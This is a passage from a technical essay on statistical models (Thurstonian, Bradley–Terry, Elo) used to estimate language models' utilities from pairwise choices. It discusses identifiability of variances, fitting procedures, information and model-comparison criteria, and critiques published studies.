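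Weak transitivity depends on the shape of the noise as well as its independence. Suppose x's utility is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, y's is 1, 6 or 8, and z's is 3, 5 or 7, all drawn independently. Each has a mean of 5, yet x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Independent normal draws can't produce this cycle, because the difference between two of them is symmetric about its mean and so exceeds that mean exactly half the time.

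In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison (1963) examined whether transitivity still holds when the assumptions of Thurstone's Case V are relaxed. He built 42 models that represent each item by a distribution on a single scale and checked which of nine testable conditions each model implied. He found that stochastic transitivity was "vulnerable in most of these models". The guarantees for separate variances therefore depend on the draws being both independent and normal, and a researcher who changes either assumption has to prove them again.

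Pooling can also create cycles. Suppose a language model ranks three outcomes x, y, z under one wording, y, z, x under a second and z, x, y under a third, and always follows the ranking for that wording. In the pooled counts, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two-thirds of the time. This is the Condorcet paradox in voting theory. No Thurstonian model can fit these counts, even though the choices under each wording are consistent. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, propose a model for such data that does not assume an overall ranking. They have in mind games where players use several skills or strategies.

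### Noise that belongs to a pair

With only three outcomes, the Thurstonian model can match any choice rates in which the rate of x over z is higher than the smaller of the other two rates. With four or more, it cannot match some patterns that moderate transitivity allows, because an outcome's variance must be the same in every comparison.

*Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior* (Carroll and De Soete, 1991) describes a traveller who is indifferent between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Acapulco. The traveller would always take Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone, but the dollar would hardly affect the choice between Hawaii and Acapulco. These choices badly violate strong transitivity, which would require the traveller always to choose Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco. A Thurstonian model can approximate them if Acapulco has a very large variance.

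That solution stops working if we add Acapulco plus one dollar as a fourth option. Suppose each holiday with the dollar beats the same holiday without it 99 per cent of the time, which requires a gap between the means of at least 2.33 times the standard deviation of the difference. The two plain holidays tie, so they have the same mean. Let g be the amount by which the dollar raises Hawaii's mean, and suppose it raises Acapulco's by no more than g. Hawaii plus a dollar and plain Acapulco then each have a standard deviation of at most g/2.33, so the standard deviation of their difference is at most √2 × g/2.33. Their means differ by g, so Hawaii plus a dollar must beat Acapulco at least Φ(2.33/√2) of the time, or 95 per cent. If the dollar adds more to Acapulco, the same bound applies to Acapulco plus a dollar against Hawaii. The traveller's actual rate would be close to 50 per cent in both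 cases.

Thurstone's full law can handle all four options because it lets the utilities of two outcomes vary together. Suppose every option has a standard deviation of 1, the extra dollar adds 0.05 to the mean, and the two versions of each holiday have a correlation of 0.9998. Then a holiday with the dollar is chosen over the same holiday without it 99 per cent of the time, and over the other holiday without it 51 per cent of the time. He and Natenzon show that this correlated version is also a moderate utility model. A similar problem could arise with any list of outcomes that share parts, such as a kayak, a kayak with a paddle, a bicycle and a bicycle with a bell. A separate variance for each outcome can't represent noise that comes from comparing two different kinds of thing, because that noise depends on the pair.

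### Which patterns count against which model

These conditions all apply to true rates, and observed rates can break them by chance. In the example with A, B and C, the gap between 0.881 and 0.690 is only about 1.5 standard errors with twenty answers per pair, and reaching three would take about eighty. A list of 500 outcomes contains more than 20 million triads, so a search through them will find many apparent violations even if the model is correct. Morrison warned against rejecting a condition because intransitive triads are too frequent, unless one can predict which items will produce them. The transitivity checks that researchers have run on language models face the same problem.

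In the table, the rates are for x over y, y over z and x over z, in that order.

| Pattern in the true rates | Example | Bradley–Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian | Thurstonian with separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over z is far higher than the two smaller steps imply | 0.60, 0.60, 0.99 | Counts against both | Can fit, with a noisy y |
| x over z lies between the other two rates | 0.88, 0.60, 0.69 | Counts against both | Can fit, with a noisy z |
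| x over z is below both other rates but above half | 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | Counts against both | Counts against it |
| Majority cycle | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | Counts against both | Counts against it |
| A small bonus nearly always wins within each of two kinds of outcome but barely matters between them | The four holidays | Counts against both | Counts against it, though correlated noise can fit |

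## Fitting the models and estimating the variances

Pairwise choices determine the means of a Thurstonian model much more precisely than its variances. Pairs with choice rates near 50 per cent give the most information about the means and almost none about the variances, and the procedure that Mazeika and colleagues use preferentially selects such pairs. In some cases a variance has no finite best estimate, so the fitted value depends on the analyst's settings.

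### How Mazeika and colleagues fit 1,000 parameters

Mazeika and colleagues estimate a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, or 1,000 parameters in all. Asking about every pair twenty times would take about 2.5 million answers. They ask about 8,965 pairs instead, 7 per cent of the total, which takes 179,300 answers and puts each outcome in about 36 pairs. A loop selects the pairs:

1. Draw 500 random pairs in which every outcome appears exactly twice, collect the answers and fit the model.
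2. Among the pairs not yet used, find those in the closest 10 per cent by fitted means whose outcomes are also in the lowest 20 per cent by number of comparisons so far.
3. Draw 500 of these at random, collect the answers and refit the model to all the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 17 times.

If too few pairs pass both filters, the loop relaxes the cut-offs and then fills any remaining places with random pairs.

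The first fit has only 500 choice rates for almost 1,000 parameters, which is too few to determine them. The first 500 pairs also usually form several separate rings of outcomes, and no comparisons link the rings to put them on a common scale. But the early fits only guide the choice of the next pairs, and by the last round there are about nine rates for every free parameter.

The fit searches for means and variances whose predicted choice rates are close to the observed ones. A figure in the first version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues labels the error as cross-entropy, which is another name for log loss. If the language model chose x over y at rate r and the fit predicts p, the loss for that pair is

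−r ln(p) − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 0.70, the loss is 0.61 if the prediction is also 0.70, 0.76 if it is 0.90 and 1.39 if it is 0.99. Every pair has twenty answers, so minimising the average loss gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood.

The paper doesn't name the optimiser or the convention that fixes the scale. A common approach is to store the logarithm of each variance, which keeps the variance positive, and to minimise the loss by gradient descent. The analyst then shifts and rescales the results so that the means have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The utilities Mazeika and colleagues report range from about −3 to 3, which would be consistent with this convention.

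Later studies have varied the procedure. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) fits a mean and a variance to each of 144 scenarios, using all 10,296 pairs. The review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that Ren and colleagues (2026) also gave each option its own mean and standard deviation. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits an equal-variance model to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, with every standard deviation set to 1.

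Errors in the variances matter less when a study needs only the order of the outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses its Thurstonian fits to rank outcomes, then tests whether a language model works harder when success would bring about an outcome from the top third of its ranking than when it would bring about one from the bottom third. This test needs only a roughly correct ranking, whereas a claim that a language model is less certain about one outcome than another depends directly on the variances.

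### The Bradley–Terry fit

Fitting Bradley–Terry is simpler because its log-likelihood is concave. Suppose the language model compared x with y n times and chose x n_x times, while Bradley–Terry predicts that it chooses x with probability p. As a function of x's score minus y's, the log-likelihood of these answers has slope n_x − np and second derivative −np(1 − p). The second derivative is always negative, so the log-likelihood for each pair is concave, and so is the sum over all pairs. Any method that keeps increasing the log-likelihood therefore approaches the same maximum, wherever it starts.

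The likelihood may also have no finite maximum. Suppose one group of outcomes won every answer against the rest. Raising all the group's scores by the same amount would leave the predictions within the group unchanged and improve the predictions for every comparison between the group and the rest, however high the scores already were. If the two groups were never compared, shifting one group's scores would not change the likelihood. The fitted scores are finite and unique, apart from the zero point, only if, however the outcomes are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If an asteroid impact lost all of its roughly 720 answers, that alone would break this condition, and its score would go to minus infinity.

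A penalty on extreme scores solves both problems. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014), which ranks students' work from comparisons by other students, adds this penalty to the equal-variance Thurstonian model through a prior, a distribution that describes which scores are plausible before seeing the data. The resulting optimisation problem is convex, so again any local optimum is also a global optimum.

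With separate variances, the log-likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be concave. Suppose x won 14 of 20 answers and the gap between the means is fixed. As the noise grows very large, the predicted rate falls towards 50 per cent and the log-likelihood levels off, which a concave function can't do once it has started to fall. With many outcomes, the log-likelihood can have several local maxima, and the optimiser may reach different variances from different starting points. Running the fit from several starting points is an easy way to check for this.

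### Counting what the choices can determine

Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number c leaves all the predictions unchanged, because c cancels:

(cμ_x − cμ_y) / √(c²σ_x² + c²σ_y²) = (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)

The zero point is arbitrary too, so with N outcomes the Thurstonian model has 2N − 2 free parameters. Bradley–Terry has N − 1, because its formula fixes the unit. In an equal-variance Thurstonian model, the common standard deviation can't be estimated, so *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets it to 1.

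A fitted variance is meaningful only relative to the spread of the means. If a language model becomes more decisive about everything, the fit will show smaller variances if it holds the spread of the means fixed, or a wider spread of means if it holds the variances fixed.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Free parameters, Bradley–Terry | Free parameters, Thurstonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
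| 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499 | 998 |

With three outcomes, the Thurstonian model has more free parameters than there are choice rates, so many sets of variances fit equally well. Four outcomes give six rates for six parameters, but the solution may not be unique. Each rate fixes the ratio of the difference between two means to √(σ_x² + σ_y²), so once we know the means, we know σ_x² + σ_y² for every pair. Four outcomes can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each time the two pairs' values must add up to the same sum of all four variances. This gives two equations, which have to determine the means. They are quadratic and can have up to four solutions, although some may require negative variances or put the outcomes in the wrong order. Five outcomes give ten rates for eight parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom to test the model.

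Counting can also give too optimistic a result. The next table shows two versions of a set of five outcomes. The variances are equal in the first version and rise ninefold from the least preferred outcome to the most preferred in the second.

| Outcome | Equal variances: mean, variance | Rising variances: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0, 0.5 | −0.80, 0.1 |
| B | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.45, 0.3 |
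| C | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| D | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.7 |
| E | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.20, 0.9 |

The two versions predict nearly the same choices. Nine of the ten rates differ by less than one percentage point, and the tenth, the rate of choosing B over A, is 69.1 per cent in one version and 71.0 per cent in the other. We would need about 2,400 answers on that pair for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The gaps between the means widen towards the top of the list by about as much as the noise grows there, so the two changes nearly cancel. When the true variances are equal, a slight upward or downward trend in the noise cancels to first order for any number of outcomes.

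Showing that a language model is noisier about the outcomes it likes, or about those it dislikes, therefore takes far more data than the number of parameters suggests. A single high-variance outcome among low-variance outcomes with similar means is easier to detect, because small changes to the means can't reproduce its effect on the choices.

### Which pairs carry information about noise

Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between two draws, √(σ_x² + σ_y²), and let z be the gap between the means divided by s. The choice rate is Φ(z). If the means are equal, z is 0 and the rate is 50 per cent for any s, so the pair carries no information about the noise. If the gap is very large, the rate stays close to 100 per cent for any moderate amount of noise. Pairs with a gap between these extremes are the most informative about the noise.

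Fisher information shows where. It is the square of how fast the rate changes with a parameter, divided by the variance of a single answer, and the standard error from n answers is about 1/√(n × information). Write φ(z) for the height of the standard normal curve at z. A small proportional increase in s changes the rate by −zφ(z) times that increase, so

information about the gap = φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

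information about the noise = z²φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

The first formula measures the gap in units of s, and the second measures proportional changes in s.

| Choice rate | z | Information about the gap | Information about the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.94 | 1.58 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

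Information about the gap is highest at a rate of 0.50, where there is no information about the noise. Information about the noise peaks at a rate of 0.94.

The loop that Mazeika and colleagues use therefore makes sense for estimating means, and they report that models fitted to its pairs predict held-out choices more accurately than models fitted to the same number of random pairs. But it steers sampling away from the pairs that would reveal the variances. Suppose the fitted means follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The closest tenth of pairs then have means less than 0.18 apart. If every outcome had a standard deviation of 0.3, the language model would choose the better outcome in such a pair at most 66 per cent of the time, and each answer would provide at most about a sixth of the peak information about noise.

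We can illustrate the effect on a single variance with an outcome that appears in 36 pairs with twenty answers each, assuming we already know its mean and everything about its opponents. The standard error of its variance would be about a fifth of the variance if all its pairs had rates of 0.94, and nearly four-fifths if its gaps were spread evenly over the range that the loop prioritizes. The real design lies between these extremes, since the first 500 pairs are random and the early fits are inaccurate about which means are close. The real standard errors are also larger than this calculation implies, because the fit estimates the means and the opponents' variances from the same answers.

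Even a well-chosen pair is hard to measure with twenty answers. A rate of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.05, so one standard error either way covers rates from about 0.89 to 0.99, and values of z from about 1.2 to 2.5. The noise could be twice as large at one end of this range as at the other. All twenty answers will agree 29 per cent of the time, in which case the pair alone gives no upper limit for z.

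Mazeika and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that twenty answers were enough to identify utilities precisely and that adding more had little effect. Their published check compares the fitted means, so it doesn't show that twenty answers are enough for the variances.

Each pair also reveals only the sum of two variances. Separating them takes a third outcome, since

σ_x² = (s_xy² + s_xz² − s_yz²) / 2

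and the errors in all three terms add up. Suppose we know the three gaps exactly, the true variances are equal, and each pair supplies twenty answers with the most information possible. The standard error of σ_x² would still be about as large as σ_x². A usable estimate requires many opponents at a range of distances.

A complete design provides this range. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, each scenario is compared with all 143 others, so the fit includes pairs with high, middling and low rates. But if the total number of questions is fixed, covering every pair leaves fewer answers for each. With ten answers per pair instead of twenty, the standard error at a rate of 0.94 would be 0.075. Reading the probabilities of the two labels directly, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does, removes the sampling error for a given prompt. A researcher who wants to estimate variances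 with a limited number of questions could also keep the adaptive loop for half of them and use the other half for pairs with predicted rates between about 0.85 and 0.98.

### Unanimous choices

If x beats y in all twenty answers, the likelihood keeps rising as z grows. The fit can increase z by widening the gap between the means or by shrinking the variances. When a convention fixes the spread of the means, the fit can't widen every gap at once, so it shrinks variances. If the language model always followed one ranking, all the variances would shrink towards zero together, and the data wouldn't determine their relative sizes.

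The same can happen to a single outcome if it always loses to everything above it and beats everything below it. Its fitted variance then drifts towards zero, and if the optimiser works with the logarithm of the variance, the final value depends on the number of steps. A fitted variance of 0.001 might become 0.0001 after a longer run with no visible change in the predictions. But twenty unanimous answers are weak evidence that there is no noise, because a true rate of 0.86 would produce them about 5 per cent of the time.

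The procedure used by Mazeika and colleagues has an optional last phase that could strengthen this effect. When the fitted model predicts a winner with high confidence for a pair the language model was never asked about, the analyst can add that winner to the data as a "pseudolabel" and refit. If the analyst records a prediction of, say, 97 per cent as a certain win, the data for the refit will be less noisy than the language model's own answers.

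A prior on the variances keeps the estimates finite, but the estimates then depend largely on the prior. Suppose the gap between two means is fixed at 1, all twenty answers agree, and the prior on s has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale (a factor of about 2.7). The best estimate of s is 0.40 if the prior is centred on 1, and 0.20 if it is centred on 0.2. The data rule out large noise but fit all small values of s about equally well, so an upper limit describes them better than an estimate.

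### The same rate against every opponent

Suppose a language model chooses outcome w 70 per cent of the time, whatever the alternative. A Thurstonian model with finite parameters can't reproduce this exactly, because it predicts that w will be chosen more often against bad outcomes than against good ones. Raising w's mean and standard deviation together can bring the predictions closer to 70 per cent. If the standard deviation is t and the mean is 0.524t, the predicted rate against any alternative approaches Φ(0.524), or 70 per cent, as t grows.

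If the opponents have means from −2 to 2 and standard deviations of 0.5, then with t = 10, w has a mean of 5.24 and predicted win rates from 63 to 77 per cent. With t = 100, its mean is 52.4 and the rates run from 69 to 71 per cent. The mean is ten times larger, but twenty answers per pair can hardly detect the change in the predictions. If w won 30 per cent of the time against every opponent, its mean would go to minus infinity instead. At exactly 50 per cent, its variance would grow without limit while its mean stayed the same.

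A runaway mean also affects the other outcomes if the analyst scales the means to a standard deviation of 1. In a list of 500 outcomes, the runaway mean ends up about 22 standard deviations above the average, while the other 499 means move closer together and their variances shrink. The predicted choices don't change, but this one outcome would create a large difference between the model's variances and those of another language model. The results of Mazeika and colleagues range from −3 to 3, which suggests that their fits had no runaway means.

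Constant rates can arise from how researchers process the answers. Suppose they count a refusal or an unreadable answer as half a vote for each outcome. If a language model refused to answer whenever a particular outcome appeared, every pair containing that outcome would become an exact tie, and the outcome's fitted variance would be very large. The same would happen if the outcome always made the language model answer "A" in both orders. Occasional refusals have a milder effect. If a language model refuses four times and votes for the same outcome sixteen times, the count becomes 18 to 2, which looks like noise even though all sixteen votes agreed.

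A penalty on large means and variances stops them from growing once the added penalty outweighs the small improvement in fit. This makes the fit stable, but the final mean and variance still depend on the strength of the penalty. The raw rates are more informative here. If an outcome's rate barely changes between its strongest and weakest opponents, the refusals and the answers in each option order may explain why.

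### Noise that similar outcomes share

The Thurstonian model assumes that each outcome's utility varies independently, but similar outcomes may rise and fall together. Suppose a kayak, a canoe and a coffee mug all have a variance of 1, and the utilities of the two boats have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the boats then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, while the difference between either boat and the mug has a variance of 2. An independent model produces exactly the same three numbers if the boats have variances of 0.2 and the mug has a variance of 1.8:

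| Difference | Shared noise, all variances 1 | Independent noise, variances 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak and canoe | 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Kayak and mug | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 + 1.8 = 2 |
| Canoe and mug | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 + 1.8 = 2 |

With the same means, both versions predict the same choices. An analyst who assumes independence could conclude that the mug's utility has nine times the variance of the kayak's, when all three outcomes have the same variance. In a longer list, one pair of similar outcomes distorts the estimates less, because each boat's variance also has to fit its comparisons with many unrelated outcomes. A large family of related outcomes, such as sums of money, could still distort the variances.

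Pairwise data isn't enough to estimate the correlations as well. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the correlated probit model, which is Thurstone's full law for any number of items, as a way to learn people's preferences for training language models. The paper makes the utilities sum to zero and fixes their total variance, to remove the ambiguities that no choice could resolve. It proves that even with these constraints, for any three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means, variances and correlations give exactly the same pairwise choice rates.

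This is plausible because, with N items, the correlated model has N − 2 more free parameters than there are pairs, or 498 more for a list of 500. Each pair's choice rate fixes only the ratio of the gap between the two means to the noise in their comparison, and in this model every pair has its own noise level. If the means all differ, we can move one of them slightly and then adjust the noise of each affected pair to restore the old ratio. In the extreme case, all the means are equal and every pair gives a rate of 50 per cent, whatever the variances and correlations.

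Asking for the best of three items can supply the missing information. Suppose the kayak, the canoe and the mug have equal means and equal variances. If the noise is independent, each is chosen a third of the time. With the correlation of 0.8 between the boats, the mug is chosen 43 per cent of the time and each boat 29 per cent, although every pairwise rate is still 50 per cent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such three-way choices determine the means and the covariances, once the ambiguities are removed.

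But three-way choices can't show whether the mug is noisy or the boats share their noise. Choices depend only on differences between utilities, and both versions in the table give those differences the same distribution. For instance, adding the same random amount to every utility would change the variances and correlations without changing any choice. With four or more outcomes, independence can be tested, because the variances of the differences must satisfy the equations used earlier to count parameters for A, B, C and D.

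A correlated model also needs more data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that every pair must appear in enough three-way comparisons, because otherwise errors in the estimated covariances can go undetected. Mazeika and colleagues can leave out 93 per cent of pairs because their model uses the same variance for an outcome in every comparison. A correlated model of 500 outcomes would have to cover all 124,750 pairs, which takes at least 41,584 different triples, each repeated many times.

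Penalties don't recover the missing information. Pulling the variances towards a common value would lower the mug's estimated variance, but an independent model would then fit the choices worse. In a correlated model fitted to pairs, infinitely many solutions fit equally well. A prior would select one of them, but if that solution were wrong, more answers on the same pairs would not correct it.

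## Which model describes language model choices better

No published study appears to have fitted the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models to the same language model choices and compared them. Researchers usually use one model and report how often it predicts the winner of a pair. This accuracy is often above 90 per cent, but it can't show whether outcomes need separate variances, because a variance never changes the predicted winner.

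### Thurstonian fits

Mazeika and colleagues study language models from 2023 and 2024, and test each fit on random pairs that were not used to fit it. Accuracy is the share of these pairs where the fit correctly predicts which option the language model chooses more often. It is 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 50.3 per cent for a simulated responder that answers "A" or "B" at random, so GPT-4o's choices clearly follow some order. Mazeika and colleagues say they adopted a random utility model because real systems can be noisy or inconsistent, but this reason would justify Bradley–Terry equally well.

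Two studies from 2026 apply the same method to newer language models.

| Study | Language models | Outcomes per fit | Accuracy | Pairs used for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o | 500 | 92.0% | Random held-out pairs |
| *How AI Systems Think About Education* | GPT-5.1 | 144 | 92.8% | All 10,296 pairs, including those fitted |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Seven, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 | 136 to 168 | 94.4% on average, from 88.9% to 100% | 459 to 701 held-out pairs |

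Accuracy also depends on the list of outcomes, so these figures don't show that newer language models are more consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, average accuracy is 98.6 per cent for saving members of different religions and 92.1 per cent for political policies. The religion list includes outcomes such as saving one Christian and saving 1,000 Christians. The fits almost always rank the larger number higher, so a list with many such pairs is easy to predict.

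Ties also affect accuracy. The fit to GPT-5.1 missed 742 pairs, but GPT-5.1 had split its ten answers evenly on 1,018 pairs, which have no winner to predict. If the scoring rule counted half of those ties as errors, the fit was right on 97.5 per cent of the other pairs. Near-ties cause a similar problem. If the true rate for a pair is 0.55, the less preferred outcome will win a majority of twenty independent answers 25 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model would often appear wrong on such pairs.

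### Bradley–Terry and Elo fits

Several studies of how language models weigh values and goals use Bradley–Terry or Elo, the chess rating system. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes Bradley–Terry as the basis of Elo. Elo uses the same formula in different units, and in the usual chess version a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Elo updates the ratings after every game, and an unexpected result changes them more than an expected one. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once.

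The best-known value study of this kind is *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), which ranks 16 values from language models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Privacy generally ranked high and creativity low. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains how the choices become ratings. When a language model picks an action, it counts as a win for each value that supports that action and a loss for each value that supports the rejected one. The study then converts the ratings into ranks from 1 to 16 and compares them with ranks obtained by asking a language model directly which of two values is more important. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same dilemmas but bootstraps the ratings by recalculating them on many random resamples of the data.

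*RobotValues* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry to the choices of models that could control household robots, again treating the values behind the chosen action as winners. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits two separate scales, one for how bad losing a goal would be and one for how severe a harm is. Leaving out any one prompt template or reversing the option order barely changes the rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This is good evidence that the rankings are stable, but a model that predicts the choice rates poorly can still produce stable rankings.

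Researchers mostly give practical reasons for choosing Bradley–Terry. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, ask language models which of two political texts is more negative, fearful or opinionated, and cite Bradley–Terry's "simplicity and ubiquity". Mattos and Ramos built their software around Bradley–Terry because it is easier to compute, has many extensions and gives nearly the same estimates as Thurstone's Case V. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* adds that the logistic curve's heavier tails fit real data better than the normal curve. These reasons favor Bradley–Terry over the equal-variance Thurstonian model, but have no bearing on whether each outcome needs its own variance.

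In the value studies, unequal noise is quite likely. A dilemma might involve a trivial breach of privacy or a catastrophic one, and some values probably vary more than others in how much is at stake. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that if choices depend on a context the fit doesn't include, and pairs are drawn uniformly, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average probability of winning, not by their expected utility. Suppose a value matters slightly less than its rivals in seven dilemmas out of ten and enormously more in the other three. It would lose most of its comparisons and rank low, even if it mattered most on average. Separate variances wouldn't correct this, because the Thurstonian model also gives the higher mean to whichever option wins more than half the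 time.

### Why accuracy can't decide

The Thurstonian model always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will win, so it rules out majority cycles. The variances affect only how often that outcome should win. They can still affect accuracy indirectly, because they are estimated together with the means and may change the order of two outcomes. But this will mostly happen when the means are similar, and those comparisons are hard to predict anyway.

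Log loss does depend on the variances, since it penalises every wrong probability. In the earlier example with one noisy outcome, A and B had standard deviations of 0.3, and C had a standard deviation of 2. The next table gives each model's log loss on this example, measured against the true rates with each pair weighted equally. The losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Model | A over B | B over C | A over C | Correct winners | Log loss |
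|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstonian, with the true values | 0.881 | 0.598 | 0.690 | 3 of 3 | 0.553 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.785 | 0.502 | 0.786 | 3 of 3 | 0.578 |
| Equal-variance Thurstonian | 0.787 | 0.496 | 0.784 | 2 of 3 | 0.578 |

Accuracy is a misleading way to compare these models. It gives the correct model and Bradley–Terry the same score, although Bradley–Terry misses every rate by about ten percentage points. It gives the equal-variance model a much lower score than Bradley–Terry because of a difference of 0.006 in one prediction. Log loss gives Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance model the same score and the correct model a better one.

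The first version of *Utility Engineering*, from February 2025, plotted log loss against language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Log loss fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.77. The later version plots accuracy instead, with a correlation of 0.76. Both plots support the claim that larger language models are easier to describe with a single scale, but neither includes a Bradley–Terry fit for comparison.

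Log loss also depends on how decisive a language model is, so a lower loss for one language model than another does not necessarily mean that the statistical model fits it better. A perfect fit has a loss of 0.20 if every true rate is 0.95, and 0.61 if every true rate is 0.70. Comparing two statistical models on the same choices avoids this problem.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome from a language model's internal activity. For larger language models, the probes' accuracy approached that of the ordinary fit. Because the probes were again judged by accuracy, this result supports the predicted means but doesn't test the variances.

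### What confidence a coin would show

Mazeika and colleagues also report each language model's average confidence. The confidence for a pair is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome, so a split of 18 to 2 gives 90 per cent. GPT-4o averages 90.3 per cent, and the random responder averages 58.7 per cent.

The random responder's figure may look surprisingly high for something with no preferences, but it is what twenty fair coin flips produce. Twenty flips rarely split exactly 10 to 10. On average, the number of heads differs from 10 by

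10 × C(20, 10) / 2²⁰ = 10 × 184,756 / 1,048,576 = 1.76

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 flips out of 20. The more common side therefore gets 11.76 flips on average, or 58.8 per cent. With ten answers per pair, as in the GPT-5.1 study, the same calculation gives 62.3 per cent. Average confidence should be judged against these baselines and not against 50 per cent, and studies with different numbers of answers per pair aren't directly comparable.

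### The price of separate variances

Adding parameters almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so the Thurstonian model has to improve it by more than chance would. Two standard criteria set a price. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) requires each extra parameter to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1 nat. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires half the natural logarithm of the number of answers, which is 6.05 nats for 179,300 answers. With 500 outcomes, the Thurstonian model has 499 more free parameters than Bradley–Terry, so the required gains per answer are

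AIC: 499 / 179,300 = 0.003 nats

BIC: 499 × 6.05 / 179,300 = 0.017 nats

We can translate these gains into errors in the predicted rates. If the true rate is p and an equal-noise model misses it by a small amount δ, the extra loss is about δ² / (2p(1 − p)). At a rate of 0.70, AIC favors including the variances if the equal-noise model is typically off by about 3.4 percentage points, and BIC does if it is off by about 8.4 points. The gain in the example with A, B and C was 0.025 nats, which is enough to favor the variances under both criteria, but most outcomes in a real list may be less unusual than C.

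The penalty varies a lot between studies. In the last row of this table, the number of outcomes is for the country list and the number of answers is the median across all the study's fits.

| Study | Outcomes | Answers | Gain needed under AIC | Gain needed under BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 | 179,300 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| *How AI Systems Think About Education* | 144 | 102,960 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
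| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | 150 | about 9,100 | 0.016 | 0.075 |

All these required gains are calculated as if the answers were independent. If a language model gave the same answer all ten times it saw a prompt, 179,300 answers would contain only as much information as 17,930. The gain needed under AIC would then be ten times as large, at 0.028 nats per recorded answer. A researcher who ignored this could easily conclude that the variances were worth including when they weren't.

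### The comparison that is missing

The two-by-two table of curves and noise assumptions calls for a test of all four models on the same counts. It could work as follows:

1. Set aside a random sample of pairs, without using the adaptive loop to choose them.
2. Fit the four models to the remaining pairs, starting each unequal-noise fit from several points and choosing any penalties by the same method.
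3. Compare the log loss on the pairs set aside. The difference within a row of the table shows the effect of separate variances, and the difference within a column shows the effect of the curve.
4. Simulate choices from the fitted Bradley–Terry model and repeat the first three steps. Any advantage for separate variances in these simulations is an artefact, because the simulated noise is equal.

This test doesn't require much data. If the better model is correct and its advantage is g nats per answer, the advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 8/g independent answers. For g = 0.003, that is about 2,700 answers, or 135 pairs with twenty answers each. Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent, so the standard error should be calculated from the variation between pairs, and several hundred pairs would be safer. Mazeika and colleagues have published their code and data,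 so the test might not require new questions.

A fair test would also include other ways of handling noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) combines several Bradley–Terry orderings and adds a coin flip. With probability α the language model picks at random, and otherwise it follows the usual formula:

P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) × π_x / (π_x + π_y)

If α is 0.2, no outcome can win more than 90 per cent of the time. Using α adds one parameter for noise, compared with 499 for separate variances. If the model with α predicted new choices equally well, there would be little reason to estimate a variance for each outcome.

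The best of these models might still describe the choices badly. Both standard models treat the answers on a pair as independent draws with one fixed rate, which does not fit the GPT-5.1 data. Ten flips of a fair coin split 5 to 5 about 25 per cent of the time and give some other mixed result about 75 per cent of the time. At any other rate, even splits are rarer still compared with other mixed results. With 1,018 even splits, there should therefore be more than 3,000 pairs with uneven but not unanimous counts, but there were only 1,672. No choice of scores or variances can produce so many exact ties, although a language model that gives the same letter in both orders would.

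### Which conclusions depend on the model

Some published findings would survive a change of model, and others might not.

| Finding | What it uses | Could the choice of model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often preferences form cycles, and average confidence | Counts | No |
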